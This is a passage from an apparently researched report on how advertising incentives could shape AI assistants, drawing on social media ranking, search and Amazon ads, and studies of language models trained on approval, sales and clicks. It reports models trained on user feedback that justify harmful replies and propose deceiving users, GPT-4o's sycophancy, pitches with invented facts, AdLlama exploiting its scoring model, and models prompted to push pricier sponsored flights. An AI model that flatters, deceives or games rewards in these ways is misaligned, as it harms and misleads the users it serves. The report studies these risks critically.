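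When asked to write out its reasoning before replying, the model nearly always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, sometimes while also proposing to deceive them. The reasoning didn't reveal an explicit plan to manipulate. But written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, so this doesn't settle whether the model had intent in the sense discussed earlier.

A similar but milder case occurred in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users found that it had begun to flatter them and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It explained in a May 2025 post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had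 kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the results of OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version.

ChatGPT had no ads at the time, so an assistant can start flattering users without any advertising incentive. But the update combined several changes, and OpenAI's account doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings alone.

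### Training on sales, votes and clicks

Approval is only a stand-in for what advertisers pay for. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used rewards closer to what advertisers want, training two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win customers, voters and social media likes. The title refers to competition that pushes everyone into behaviour that leaves them all worse off. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages under instructions to stay true to the facts provided. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, then chose between the messages, and El and Zou trained the model on the one that most preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

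After training, the researchers had the model compete against its untrained version. In the sales task, GPT-4o flagged pitches that might count as unfair or deceptive under American consumer law. In the other two tasks, it flagged disinformation, defined as any number that wasn't in the source material. The table gives the results for the second version of the training. A gain of 5.9 points means the trained model won 55.9% of the time.

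| Task | Model | Gain over an even split (points) | Messages flagged before training | Messages flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The share of Qwen's social media posts with invented numbers nearly tripled, the clearest increase. In one case, a news report gave a death toll of at least 78 and the trained model wrote 80. But Llama's social media posts became more accurate while winning more often, so popularity and accuracy don't always conflict.

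The sales results matter most for advertising, and they are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training runs. The 6.3% is a margin in head-to-head contests, not an increase in the amount sold. The 14% is a rise from 2.28% to 2.60% in the share of Llama's pitches flagged as misleading, or about three more in every thousand. GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times and flagged 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54% before training and 2.73%, 2.54% and 2.54% after, so nearly all of the rise comes from one low reading before training. Qwen's share of misleading pitches rose although its sales hardly improved, so it's hard to argue that deception won customers.

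El and Zou repeated all their experiments with a second simulated audience, defined by age, sex, education, income and location instead of short biographies. The evidence on sales was stronger in one case, where misleading pitches from Llama rose from 2.4% to 3.6% and all three measurements after training were higher than all three before. On average across the models and training methods, misleading pitches increased by 18%. But invented numbers in campaign statements didn't increase on average, and social media posts that encouraged dangerous or illegal acts became slightly rarer.

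They also tested some of the sales pitches on people. In 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, participants said the trained Llama model's description would make them more likely to buy, which is close to the result with simulated customers. But the choices came from only 38 people judging 49 products, and the statistical test treated every choice as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The participants also had no product to check the pitch against. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product information never mentioned the material. A real buyer could return the case if it turned out to be made of something else, but someone comparing only descriptions would have no way to notice the error.

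Meta has run a far larger test with real users. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a model that rewrites advertisers' text. The team took Meta's records of ads that differed only in wording and made about 7 million pairs in which one version had drawn more clicks. They trained a second model on these pairs to score new text, then used its scores as AdLlama's reward.

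For ten weeks in 2024, Meta gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or an earlier model that had learned to imitate well-written ads. Those with AdLlama got clicks on about 3.3% of views, compared with 3.1% for the others. After adjusting for differences between advertisers, Jiang and colleagues estimated the relative improvement at 6.7%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their ads.

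This shows that a company can train a language model on an advertising measure and that real people then click more. Jiang and colleagues measured clicks, views and the number of ads created, but not whether the new text was accurate or whether people were glad they had clicked. AdLlama may have learned to describe products more clearly, to exaggerate, or both.

One detail does support part of Barcay's argument. AdLlama's scores kept rising during training, but after a certain point its text became repetitive or irrelevant. It had begun to exploit flaws in the scoring model, which picked the more popular of two texts only about 57% of the time. The team noticed because the text was visibly bad, and they used an earlier version. A persuasive falsehood would be harder to spot. Advertisers also have to approve AdLlama's text before users see it, while an assistant's answers don't go through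 that check.

### Simulated users and small models

Apart from Meta's study and the GPT-4o update, all of this training used simulated users, and the researchers decided how those users would react. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarisation effect into their program, and Williams and colleagues instructed some simulated users to reward harmful replies. If real people don't react like that, the strategies these systems learned would not be rewarded.

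Manipulation might be more or less rewarding with real users than with simulated ones. El and Zou acknowledge that people can draw on outside knowledge and punish invented claims, which would make such claims less rewarding. But people also get lonely, tired and attached to an assistant in ways that simulated users may not reproduce. Williams and colleagues argue that their conclusion doesn't depend on the typical user being easy to exploit, because 2% of users being exploitable was enough. That is a fair defence of the therapy result, but it doesn't show that the same thing would happen with purchases, where a manipulated customer may complain a week later and the company may count the complaint.

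The models are also small by current standards. Most had 7 or 8 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Williams and colleagues found similar increases in harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, so the effect isn't limited to Llama. A more capable model might be better at recognising which users to exploit, but it might also retain more of its safety training. El and Zou also trained one commercial model, GPT-4o-mini, and its sales pitches won up to 58% of contests against the original version. El and Zou didn't report how often those pitches were misleading. OpenAI's service allowed training on the sales task but blocked it on the election task.

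None of these studies trained an assistant's answers on ad revenue. AdLlama's reward came from ads, but it writes text that readers know is advertising. The models in *Moloch's Bargain* wrote sales pitches, which customers expect to be one-sided. Barcay's job-seeker, however, asked for advice, and the suspected slant was in the assistant's choice of topic, which none of the experiments measured. A direct test would train two copies of an assistant, only one of them on ad revenue, and count how often each answers the interview question by talking about clothes.

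## Evidence from social media feeds ranked for engagement

Social media feeds are the closest thing to that test on real people. Since the 2010s, Facebook, YouTube and their ad-funded rivals have used predicted engagement to choose what billions of people see. The results are unusually well documented because insiders leaked Facebook's research and outsiders have compared ranked feeds with unranked ones.

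### From predicted clicks to a ranked feed

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explains the method in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. When someone opens an app, the system narrows the available posts to a few hundred. For each of these it predicts how likely the user is to like it, comment on it or share it, mostly from how similar users responded to similar posts. YouTube predicts how long the user will watch. The system then multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and shows the highest scores first:

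$$\text{score} = \sum_{k} P(k) \times w_k$$

Here *P(k)* is the predicted chance of a response such as a comment, and *w*ₖ is the weight that the company gives that response. Twitter published a formula of this kind in 2023. The company also multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four, according to Narayanan's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute).

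In early 2018, Facebook gave a like 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a substantial comment 30, Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. Reactions counted for more than likes because Facebook took them as a sign that a post had made a stronger emotional impression, according to Nieman Lab (2021). The company later cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to 1.5, and in autumn 2020 it decided to cut it to zero. The table scores two invented posts using the first and last of the "angry" reaction's weights.

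| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of an angry reaction | Chance of a comment | Score if anger is worth 5 | Score if anger is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's photo of her first race | 30% | 0% | 1% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A friend's attack on a politician | 5% | 10% | 1% | 0.85 | 0.35 |

The attack ranks first under the original weight. Setting the weight on anger to zero puts the photo first, although the user is as likely to respond to each post as before. But if the attack had a 2% chance of getting a comment, it would score 0.65 and still rank first with that weight at zero. People often comment when they are angry, so changing one weight may not be enough.

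The formula contains no term for money. Narayanan explains that a company can't trace its ad revenue, or a user's long-term satisfaction, back to a single post. It can see at once whether the user responded, so it uses engagement as a stand-in. Another Knight First Amendment Institute essay links engagement to advertising more directly, saying that companies tune their feeds for time, engagement and return visits because these represent the attention they can sell.

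Facebook's owner, Meta, earned $63.06 billion of its $64.60 billion revenue from ads in the third quarter of 2026, according to ABP Live's *Meta Q3 Results 2026* (2026). Meta showed 10% more ads than a year earlier and charged 14% more for each, which accounts for almost all of the growth in ad revenue. Its finance chief said AI investments had helped increase that revenue, partly through "stronger engagement" and better recommendations.

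### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

During 2017, people liked, commented on and reshared Facebook posts less, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. In January 2018, Facebook announced that it would rank posts for "meaningful social interactions". Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said people would spend less time on the site but get more out of it. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reported that, according to leaked documents, the company also wanted to reverse the fall in engagement, a reason it publicised less.

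In its research on the weights, Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful. Metz reports that the company also ran experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. The weights therefore reflected partly what users valued and partly what kept them posting.

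By the company's main measures, the change worked. The decline in comments slowed, and more people used Facebook each day. A 2019 internal note also recorded higher revenue. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, while Metz reports that time spent looking at the News Feed rose, but they may be describing different measures or periods.

In repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse. According to an internal slideshow described by Gizmodo, feed ranking in general increased the time people spent on Facebook, but employees found that it fostered worse friendships.

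Facebook's researchers also found that publishers and political parties were changing what they posted. The head of BuzzFeed, an online publisher, complained that divisive posts were spreading while its articles on self-care and animals struggled. In November 2018, an internal analysis found that negative comments on links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and sites were associated with more clicks on those links. A Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Spanish parties told Facebook that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

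These documents are good evidence of what Facebook knew but weaker evidence of what the ranking caused, because BuzzFeed had lost traffic and the parties were excusing their own attacks. None of the published findings compares similar parties with and without the change. Facebook spokesman Andy Stone replied that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed. The leaked documents also record a benefit, in that users found posts shared by close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances.

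Facebook seems to have corrected problems that reduced use much faster than those that spread outrage. In April 2018, staff found that the new ranking was reducing daily use on Android phones in India. By the end of September, the company was giving more weight to video in 11 countries. In April 2019, a data scientist proposed reducing outrage by limiting how far reshared posts spread among people who didn't know or follow the original poster. A year later, Facebook removed a related boost for posts likely to travel through long chains of reshares, but only for political and health topics and in a few countries.

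Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, asked Zuckerberg to extend that fix. By her account, he was open to testing it but wouldn't launch it if there was a "material tradeoff" with the interaction metric. Facebook didn't announce wider tests of a similar change to political content until August 2021. Caution about the metric probably wasn't the only reason for the delay. James Barnes, a former employee, told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had become so complex that the company didn't understand how the change might backfire.

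### Meta's income from scam ads

In November 2025, Reuters reported, based on leaked documents, that Meta had projected that 10.1% of its 2024 revenue, or about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. According to the documents, Meta showed its users about 15 billion ads a day that bore clear signs of fraud. The Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints this report and its follow-ups.

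Meta banned advertisers only if its systems predicted with at least 95% certainty that they were committing fraud. It charged other suspected scammers more to win an ad auction. This reduced the number of scam ads but increased the revenue from each one that ran. Its personalisation system also tended to show more scam ads to people who had clicked on one.

In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could take no action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million, Reuters reported. According to one document, Meta anticipated fines of up to $1 billion. According to another, the scam ads with the highest legal risk brought in an estimated $3.5 billion every six months. If fines were the only cost, Meta would have profited from these ads even if regulators caught it every time.

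In 2024, about 19% of Meta's revenue from Chinese advertisers came from scams and other banned ads. A special enforcement team cut this share to 9% in half a year. Meta then disbanded the team and resumed accepting new Chinese ad agencies, and by mid-2025 the share had risen back to about 16%. So Meta knew how to remove many of these ads, and the documents show it was concerned about the lost revenue.

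Meta disputes much of this. Stone called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true figure was lower, but declined to give it. He said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, that the China team had always been temporary, and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure. According to Stone, user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and charging suspected scammers more had slightly reduced total ad revenue. If so, Meta gave up some money to protect users, though the documents suggest it had decided in advance roughly how much.

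### An audit of Twitter

Independent researchers can test a ranked feed by comparing it with an unranked one. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), with 806 American Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranker chose for each person, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. They showed participants both sets in random order, without ads, and asked about each tweet.

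The table gives the average difference between the ranked and chronological feeds. The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how much answers varied within the chronological feed. By the usual rule of thumb, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
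| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

The last two rows matter most for the question of incentives. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. Yet Milli and colleagues found that users liked the tweets it selected only slightly more overall, and liked the political ones less. The ranking led people to respond to political posts that they said they didn't want.

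Ranking by what users say they want had its own drawback. Each person rated roughly 20 tweets, and the researchers built a feed from the ten that person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents hardly fell. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and readers saw no more of their own side than in the other feeds.

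This test was limited because there were only 20 tweets to choose from, and half of them had already been selected for engagement. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The ranker influenced even the chronological feed, since people tend to follow accounts that it has shown them.

### Experiments that changed people's feeds

A feed could make people angry briefly without having a lasting effect on their views. During the 2020 US election campaign, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds and left others with the usual ranking. The sample on each platform included more than 20,000 people. After three months, people with chronological feeds were spending much less time on the platforms, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they disliked the other party's supporters. Milli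 and colleagues compare this result with their own.

The Polish party's account suggests that ranking changes politics by changing what everyone posts. The experiment couldn't test this, because a few thousand people with chronological feeds still see posts that others wrote for the ranked one. Critics led by Chhandak Bagchi also pointed out in *Science* in 2024 that Meta had made emergency changes to its ranking around the election, which reduced unreliable news in ordinary feeds. The experiment may therefore have compared chronological feeds with a ranked feed that showed less unreliable news than usual.

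Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) tested a narrower change and found an effect. For ten days during the 2024 campaign, their browser extension moved posts that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes either up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people on X (formerly Twitter). Participants who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more felt colder, by about two points on a 100-point scale. That is a small change, though ten days is a short time. The two experiments don't contradict each other, because a chronological feed changes many things at once and some of the effects may cancel out.

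The simulated recommenders made partisan users more extreme so that they would click more, but nobody has confirmed that a real platform does this. The best-known suspicion of this kind was that YouTube led viewers step by step towards extremist videos. Milli and colleagues note that later studies found people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, so many of them may have been looking for such material.

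### The trials over addictive design

Courts have dealt with a different harm, compulsive use by children. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed their products and failed to warn users of the risks. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that the jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages to a 20-year-old woman identified as Kaley. Meta's 70% share equals about nine minutes of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial, according to FOX 11's *Jury announces verdict in LA social media addiction trial* (2026).

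Kaley started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. Her lawyers blamed endless feeds, autoplaying videos, and notifications, according to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*. The jurors were told to ignore the content of the posts and videos she saw, because American law shields platforms from liability for what others post. The verdict therefore concerns how the products held her attention and offers little guidance on which posts a ranker should choose. Her lawyers only had to prove that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her problems, and the jury was not unanimous.

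Meta argued that Kaley's mental health problems had other causes, including a turbulent home life, and that nobody can link teenagers' mental health to a single app. YouTube said it was a video platform, not social media, and that Kaley had watched its endlessly scrolling short videos for an average of one minute a day. Meta appealed in July 2026 (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026), and YouTube followed within a week (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

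A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million, but that case was about the state's child exploitation laws. In August 2026, Meta (2026) announced a settlement with 52 attorneys general, worth up to about $18.59 billion, to end litigation over social media and teenagers' mental health. Patton (2026), in *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip*, reports that the payments run over ten years and that the agreement also limits teenagers' use. Meta recorded a charge of $9.89 billion for the settlement in the third quarter and still made a net profit of $9.86 billion. Because the litigation was settled, no court ruled on the states' claims.

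### How far the precedent applies to assistants

Companies that run assistants can count replies, return visits and clicks on ads as easily as Facebook counted comments, but these counts don't show whether the advice was good. Facebook surveyed tens of thousands of people before it chose its ranking weights and said publicly that it wanted to improve people's well-being. By its own staff's account, the ranking still ended up rewarding outrage. So good intentions at the start are not much protection if an assistant's makers judge it by engagement.

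An assistant's maker could also be slow to correct a known harm, since it would face the same choice between fixing the harm and protecting a metric it values. The pressure to protect ad income should be weaker at OpenAI than at Meta for now, because ads bring in about 6% of OpenAI's revenue and about 98% of Meta's. That pressure would increase if OpenAI's advertising grew faster than its subscriptions.

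An assistant writes its own answers, whereas a feed selects posts that other people have written. Much of the trouble at Facebook came from publishers and political parties that learned which posts the ranking algorithm favored. Sellers can still adapt the web pages an assistant reads, but authors aren't competing to provoke its users, and its developer can correct bad behavior directly through training.

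The user's request also limits what an assistant can do. Narayanan points out that a platform has almost complete control over what it recommends, whereas search results stay relatively close to what the user searched for. Someone who asks about running shoes will notice if the answer is about a political scandal, but is less likely to notice if it favours one brand. An assistant is more like a feed when it suggests what to ask next or starts a conversation itself, because then the company chooses the topic.

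Bias in an assistant would probably be harder to detect than bias in a feed. Milli and colleagues could compare Twitter's ranking with the chronological feed Twitter offered, but an assistant's answers have no equivalent neutral baseline. Facebook's engineers could find the weight their ranking gave to angry reactions and set it to zero, whereas a language model's preference for a sponsor's shoe could be spread across billions of unlabeled parameters.

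## Evidence from paid ranking in search engines and online shops

Paid ranking is a closer precedent for advertising in assistants than social media feeds are, because people bring questions to a search engine, as they do to an assistant, and sellers pay to appear beside or above the results. Google has sold search ads since 2000, two years after Brin and Page's warning, and Amazon began charging sellers for placement around 2012. Lawsuits have since made public some of what managers at both companies wrote about the tension between ad revenue and good results.

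### How Google's ads came to resemble its results

Google used to show text ads in a column to the right of the results and in a coloured box above them. In April 2007, it announced that the box would change from blue to yellow (Google, 2007). It also stopped treating a click anywhere in the box as a click on the ad, which protected users and advertisers from accidental clicks.

The table lists the main changes since then. Most of the dates come from Search Engine Land's *A visual history of Google ad labeling in search results* and *Google Ads label is now a bold black text Sponsored label*.

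| Date | How Google marked text ads |
|---|---|
| 2007 | Yellow background |
| End of 2013 | No background; tests of a yellow "Ad" label beside each ad |
| 2014 | Yellow "Ad" label worldwide, much smaller than in the first tests |
| 2016 | Green label, the same colour as the web addresses in ads and ordinary results |
| 2017 | Green letters on white, with a thin green border |
| 2019 | Black letters and no border, on phones |
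| 2022 | The word "Sponsored" in bold black on its own line, on phones |
| 2025 | One larger "Sponsored results" label above a group of ads |

Until the end of 2013, only a background colour showed where Google's ads ended. Google removed it a few months after the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, warned search engines that ads were becoming harder to recognise. In February 2016, Google also removed the right-hand column of ads on desktop computers and began showing up to four ads above the results for searches it considered highly commercial. The ads were now in the same column as the results and looked much like them.

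Google described several of these changes as tidying up. It said that more than two-thirds of users in tests of the 2019 phone design found the page quicker to scan. It also said it had checked that users could still tell ads from ordinary results with the green label of 2016, according to MarTech's *Green is in, yellow is out in Google text ad labels*. The two latest changes moved toward clearer labeling. Google wanted the 2022 label to be "prominent and clear", Search Engine Roundtable's *Official* (2022) reported. Google says the newest label stays visible as people scroll and comes with a button that hides the ads.

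Outside researchers disagree about how many people the labels mislead. In *Advertising Disclosures*, Benjamin Edelman and Duncan Gilchrist (2012) changed the labels on search ads to "paid advertisement" for randomly chosen users, who clicked on about a quarter fewer ads than those who saw "sponsored link" or "ad". The difference was largest among people with little education or online experience. Dirk Lewandowski (2017) surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 German internet users and found that only a small minority could reliably pick out the ads in screenshots of Google's results pages.

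But Navdeep Sahni and Harikesh Nair (2020), in *Sponsorship Disclosure and Consumer Deception*, varied the ad labels shown to more than 200,000 users of a restaurant search app and found no evidence that the usual labels deceived people. Choosing a restaurant takes some thought, and many users who saw an ad kept looking before they decided. People may also fail to recognise labelled ads in a quiz and still choose sensibly. None of these studies followed the same users as Google changed its ad labels, so they can't show how much each redesign mattered.

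### The pressure for more searches

In February 2019, Google's finance staff asked the search team to raise its targets for daily users in the United States and Germany, because revenue was weak. Shashi Thakur, a manager in the search team, refused. "There was a good reason our founders separated search from ads," he wrote. The emails, headed *Re: Getting ridiculous*, became public in 2023 during the US government's antitrust trial against Google.

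His colleague Nick Fox compared Google to a factory in which the ads team was responsible for the price of each widget and the search team for the number produced. The ads team thought the search team was doing too little to increase that number. Fox still thought the search team had the right approach. He wrote that the ads team's approach had produced strong revenue growth, but also "2.5 screens of ads on mobile queries".

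Thakur explained why the number of searches was a bad target. If Google helps people find what they want in fewer steps, they search less and see fewer ads. He expected this to bring them back more often, so good search would benefit Google in the end. But the team couldn't focus closely on increasing searches without giving up its work on making them efficient.

Poor search results can increase a search engine's revenue. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi et al., 2012) describes a bug that made Microsoft's search engine, Bing, show some users very poor results. These users made over 10% more searches and brought in over 30% more revenue, because they had to search again and the ads looked better next to bad results.

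On 5 February, Jerry Dischler, a senior manager in Google's ads team, emailed colleagues with the subject line *CONFIDENTIAL: search revenue code yellow*. Code yellow is Google's term for an urgent problem that takes priority over other work, and this one lasted seven weeks, Gizmodo reports. The next day Ben Gomes, then head of search, wrote that "we are getting too close to the money". He was happy for his team to investigate why people were searching less, "but not to help with revenue loss". He added that he could be persuaded either way.

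By May, the ads team was asking for specific product changes. Seven months earlier, Google had changed the address bar in its Chrome web browser in a way that reduced searches. Anil Sabharwal, who ran Chrome, wrote in *Re: Important SQV Update* that everyone agreed undoing the change would be worse for users. He offered other ways to increase searches, such as better suggestions as people typed. Dischler replied that this wouldn't be enough, and that the sales team was about to miss its quota for the second quarter in a row. "How badly do we want to hit our numbers this quarter?" he asked. The emails in the exhibit end without a decision.

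Dischler also mentioned that the search team was speeding up a new phone layout, due by the end of May, which would be "very revenue positive". Google launched the phone design with the black ad label that month. It was probably the same layout, but Dischler didn't describe it in the email or explain where the extra revenue would come from.

These emails are good evidence that ad targets put pressure on product decisions, and that some managers resisted. They contain no sign that an advertiser could buy a better place in the ordinary results. The writer Ed Zitron went further in *The Man Who Killed Google Search* (2024), arguing that the ads side had won and that Google had let its results get worse. Google described his claim about one ranking update as baseless speculation and said its ad systems don't affect ordinary results. According to The Star's *Google's 2019 'Code Yellow' blurred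 line between search, ads* (2023), Google argued in court that it had won about 90% of the market by having the better product.

### What the court decided about Google

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads that appear with it. The ruling was based on Google's payments to Apple and others to be the default search engine on their devices, not on the emails about ads and search.

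Mehta's findings on ad prices mainly concern advertisers. He found that Google could raise the price of text ads without considering what rivals charged, and that it did so in small steps so that advertisers would mistake the increases for normal auction fluctuations. Dischler testified at the trial that Google sometimes raised prices by 5% for a typical advertiser and by as much as 10% for some searches. Google's defence was that its ads had become more valuable to advertisers.

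In a 2020 study, Google estimated that it would not lose search revenue even if it made its results significantly worse. In the earlier example of a $6 commission, steering stopped being profitable once the chance of losing the user passed 15%. But Google's study suggests that a company with its market position may lose so little revenue from bad results that users' reactions hardly restrain it.

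However, Mehta did not find that Google had made its results worse to sell more ads. He called its search engine the best in the industry and credited the company's engineers and business decisions for that. Google appealed in January 2026.

### Amazon's alleged "defects"

Amazon places sponsored products among ordinary results, in much the same format. In 2023, the FTC and a group of states sued the company for illegally maintaining a monopoly in online retail, and part of their complaint is about these ads. According to Fortune (2023), they allege that Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, told staff in 2014 "to go big, very big" on advertising, and that the number of ads in one mobile search rose fivefold within a year.

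According to the complaint, Amazon staff called irrelevant ads "defects", and Bezos told executives at a key meeting to "accept more defects". The FTC alleges that the ads brought in more than Amazon lost by making shopping worse. According to another passage, quoted by Press Herald, executives acknowledged "harm to consumers" because helpful ordinary results could hardly beat "barely relevant sponsored content".

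If this is accurate, Amazon made roughly the calculation in the $6 example and found that it could bear the loss of shoppers. But Amazon's opponents wrote the complaint and chose which phrases to quote. Amazon's general counsel, David Zapolsky, responded in 2023 that the challenged practices had helped spur competition and innovation in retail.

No court has ruled on the allegations. The trial is due to begin in late March 2027 (Koenig, 2026, *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*). In October a judge refused to postpone it (Koenig, 2026, *Amazon Can't Push Back FTC Antitrust Trial*), and in late November both sides were still trying to narrow it (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Says Amazon Can't Cut Delivery From Antitrust Trial*). The main claim is that Amazon kept prices across online retail artificially high, so a verdict may not settle whether irrelevant ads harmed shoppers.

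In August 2026, the FTC and 22 states filed another suit against Amazon, this time over its ad prices. Amazon told advertisers that the winner of an auction would pay one cent more than the runner-up's bid. The suit alleges that winners paid their full bid about 80% of the time, according to CBS News' *FTC and 22 states sue Amazon over alleged secret ad surcharge scheme*. Scripps News' *FTC sues Amazon, alleging it overcharged advertisers* reports that the FTC puts the overcharge at more than $20 billion across 1.2 million advertisers and claims that shoppers eventually bore the cost.

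Amazon replies that advertisers bid according to the sales they get, whatever they have been told about the auction, and that average winning bids for sponsored products halved between 2019 and 2025. It also estimates that advertisers saved over $8 billion because it prioritizes an ad's relevance over bid size. The claim about relevance appears to conflict with the allegation about defects, but the two cover different years and both could be true.

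### Effects on what shoppers buy

Ilan Strauss, Tim O'Reilly and Mariana Mazzucato compared sponsored and ordinary listings in *Amazon's Algorithmic Rents* (2023). They found that the most-clicked sponsored products were about 17% more expensive and ranked about a third lower by Amazon's own measure of relevance. But the comparison wasn't an experiment. Some of the more expensive products may have been better, and new products rank low at first regardless of quality because Amazon's ranking takes past sales into account.

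The best evidence that paid placement helps users comes from a randomised experiment on 3.3 million American users of a search engine, reported in *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?* (Sahni and Charles Zhang, 2024). The search engine made ads less prominent for one group, and that group used it less than people who saw the usual amount of advertising. Sahni and Zhang think people learned from the ads about newer and smaller businesses that were missing from the ordinary results.

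More searches could also mean that people were struggling to find things, as they were with Bing's bug. This experiment is more convincing because users with more prominent ads also came back for more separate sessions, which frustrated users would be unlikely to do. The experiment varied only how prominent the ads were, so the result doesn't apply to every amount of advertising. It also doesn't show whether the people who clicked got a good price.

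### Separation on paper and drift in practice

There is no public proof that Google ever let advertisers buy a higher place in its ordinary results. In that narrow sense, the separation its founders wanted seems to have held for about 25 years. Over the same period, the ads lost their background shading, moved into the main column and took up more of the screen. OpenAI promises "answer independence", meaning that ads don't influence what ChatGPT answers. It could keep that promise and still make its ads larger, more frequent and less clearly labelled.

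Google's managers also argued about a target that an assistant's maker could easily adopt. A company paid per ad view could get more messages from each user without changing the assistant's recommendations. The assistant would only have to ask an unnecessary question or leave out a detail that the user would then request.

Advertising can affect a company's product even when most of the company's income comes from elsewhere. Amazon earned more than $68 billion from ads in 2025, out of nearly $717 billion in total revenue, according to Outlook Business' *FTC, 22 US States Sue Amazon Over Alleged $20 Bn Ad Auction*. Ads were therefore about 9.5% of its revenue, not far above the 6% at OpenAI, and they were a much smaller share when Bezos allegedly gave his instruction. Their share of profit is probably higher, because selling an ad costs far less than shipping a parcel.

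There are good reasons to doubt that assistants will follow the same path. Google's default deals protected it from competition, and Mehta's ruling depends on that protection. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini compete for users who can open another app in seconds, although switching permanently is harder. OpenAI could also lose subscribers if its reputation suffers. Google's ad labels became more prominent again in 2022 and 2025, so the drift can be reversed.

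Outsiders can check whether ads in assistants are changing as Google's search ads did. They can count the ads per conversation, measure how much of the screen the ads fill and regularly test whether users recognise them. If those figures held steady for several years while ad revenue grew, Google's history would look like a poor guide to what assistants will do.

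## Tests of language models that are told to favour a sponsor

A company can ask its assistant to favour a sponsor without retraining it, by putting the request in the system prompt, the instructions that an operator gives a language model before a conversation and that users don't normally see. Researchers have written such prompts themselves and counted how often models followed them against the user's interests.

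### A booking assistant with sponsors

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models from seven families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each model played the assistant on a flight-booking website. One version of the system prompt included the instruction to "prioritize displaying flights from the following sponsoring airlines". A customer wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai the same day, and the model could choose between two economy flights with similar schedules. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $699. On average the sponsored flight was more than twice the price, although the paper describes it as almost twice.

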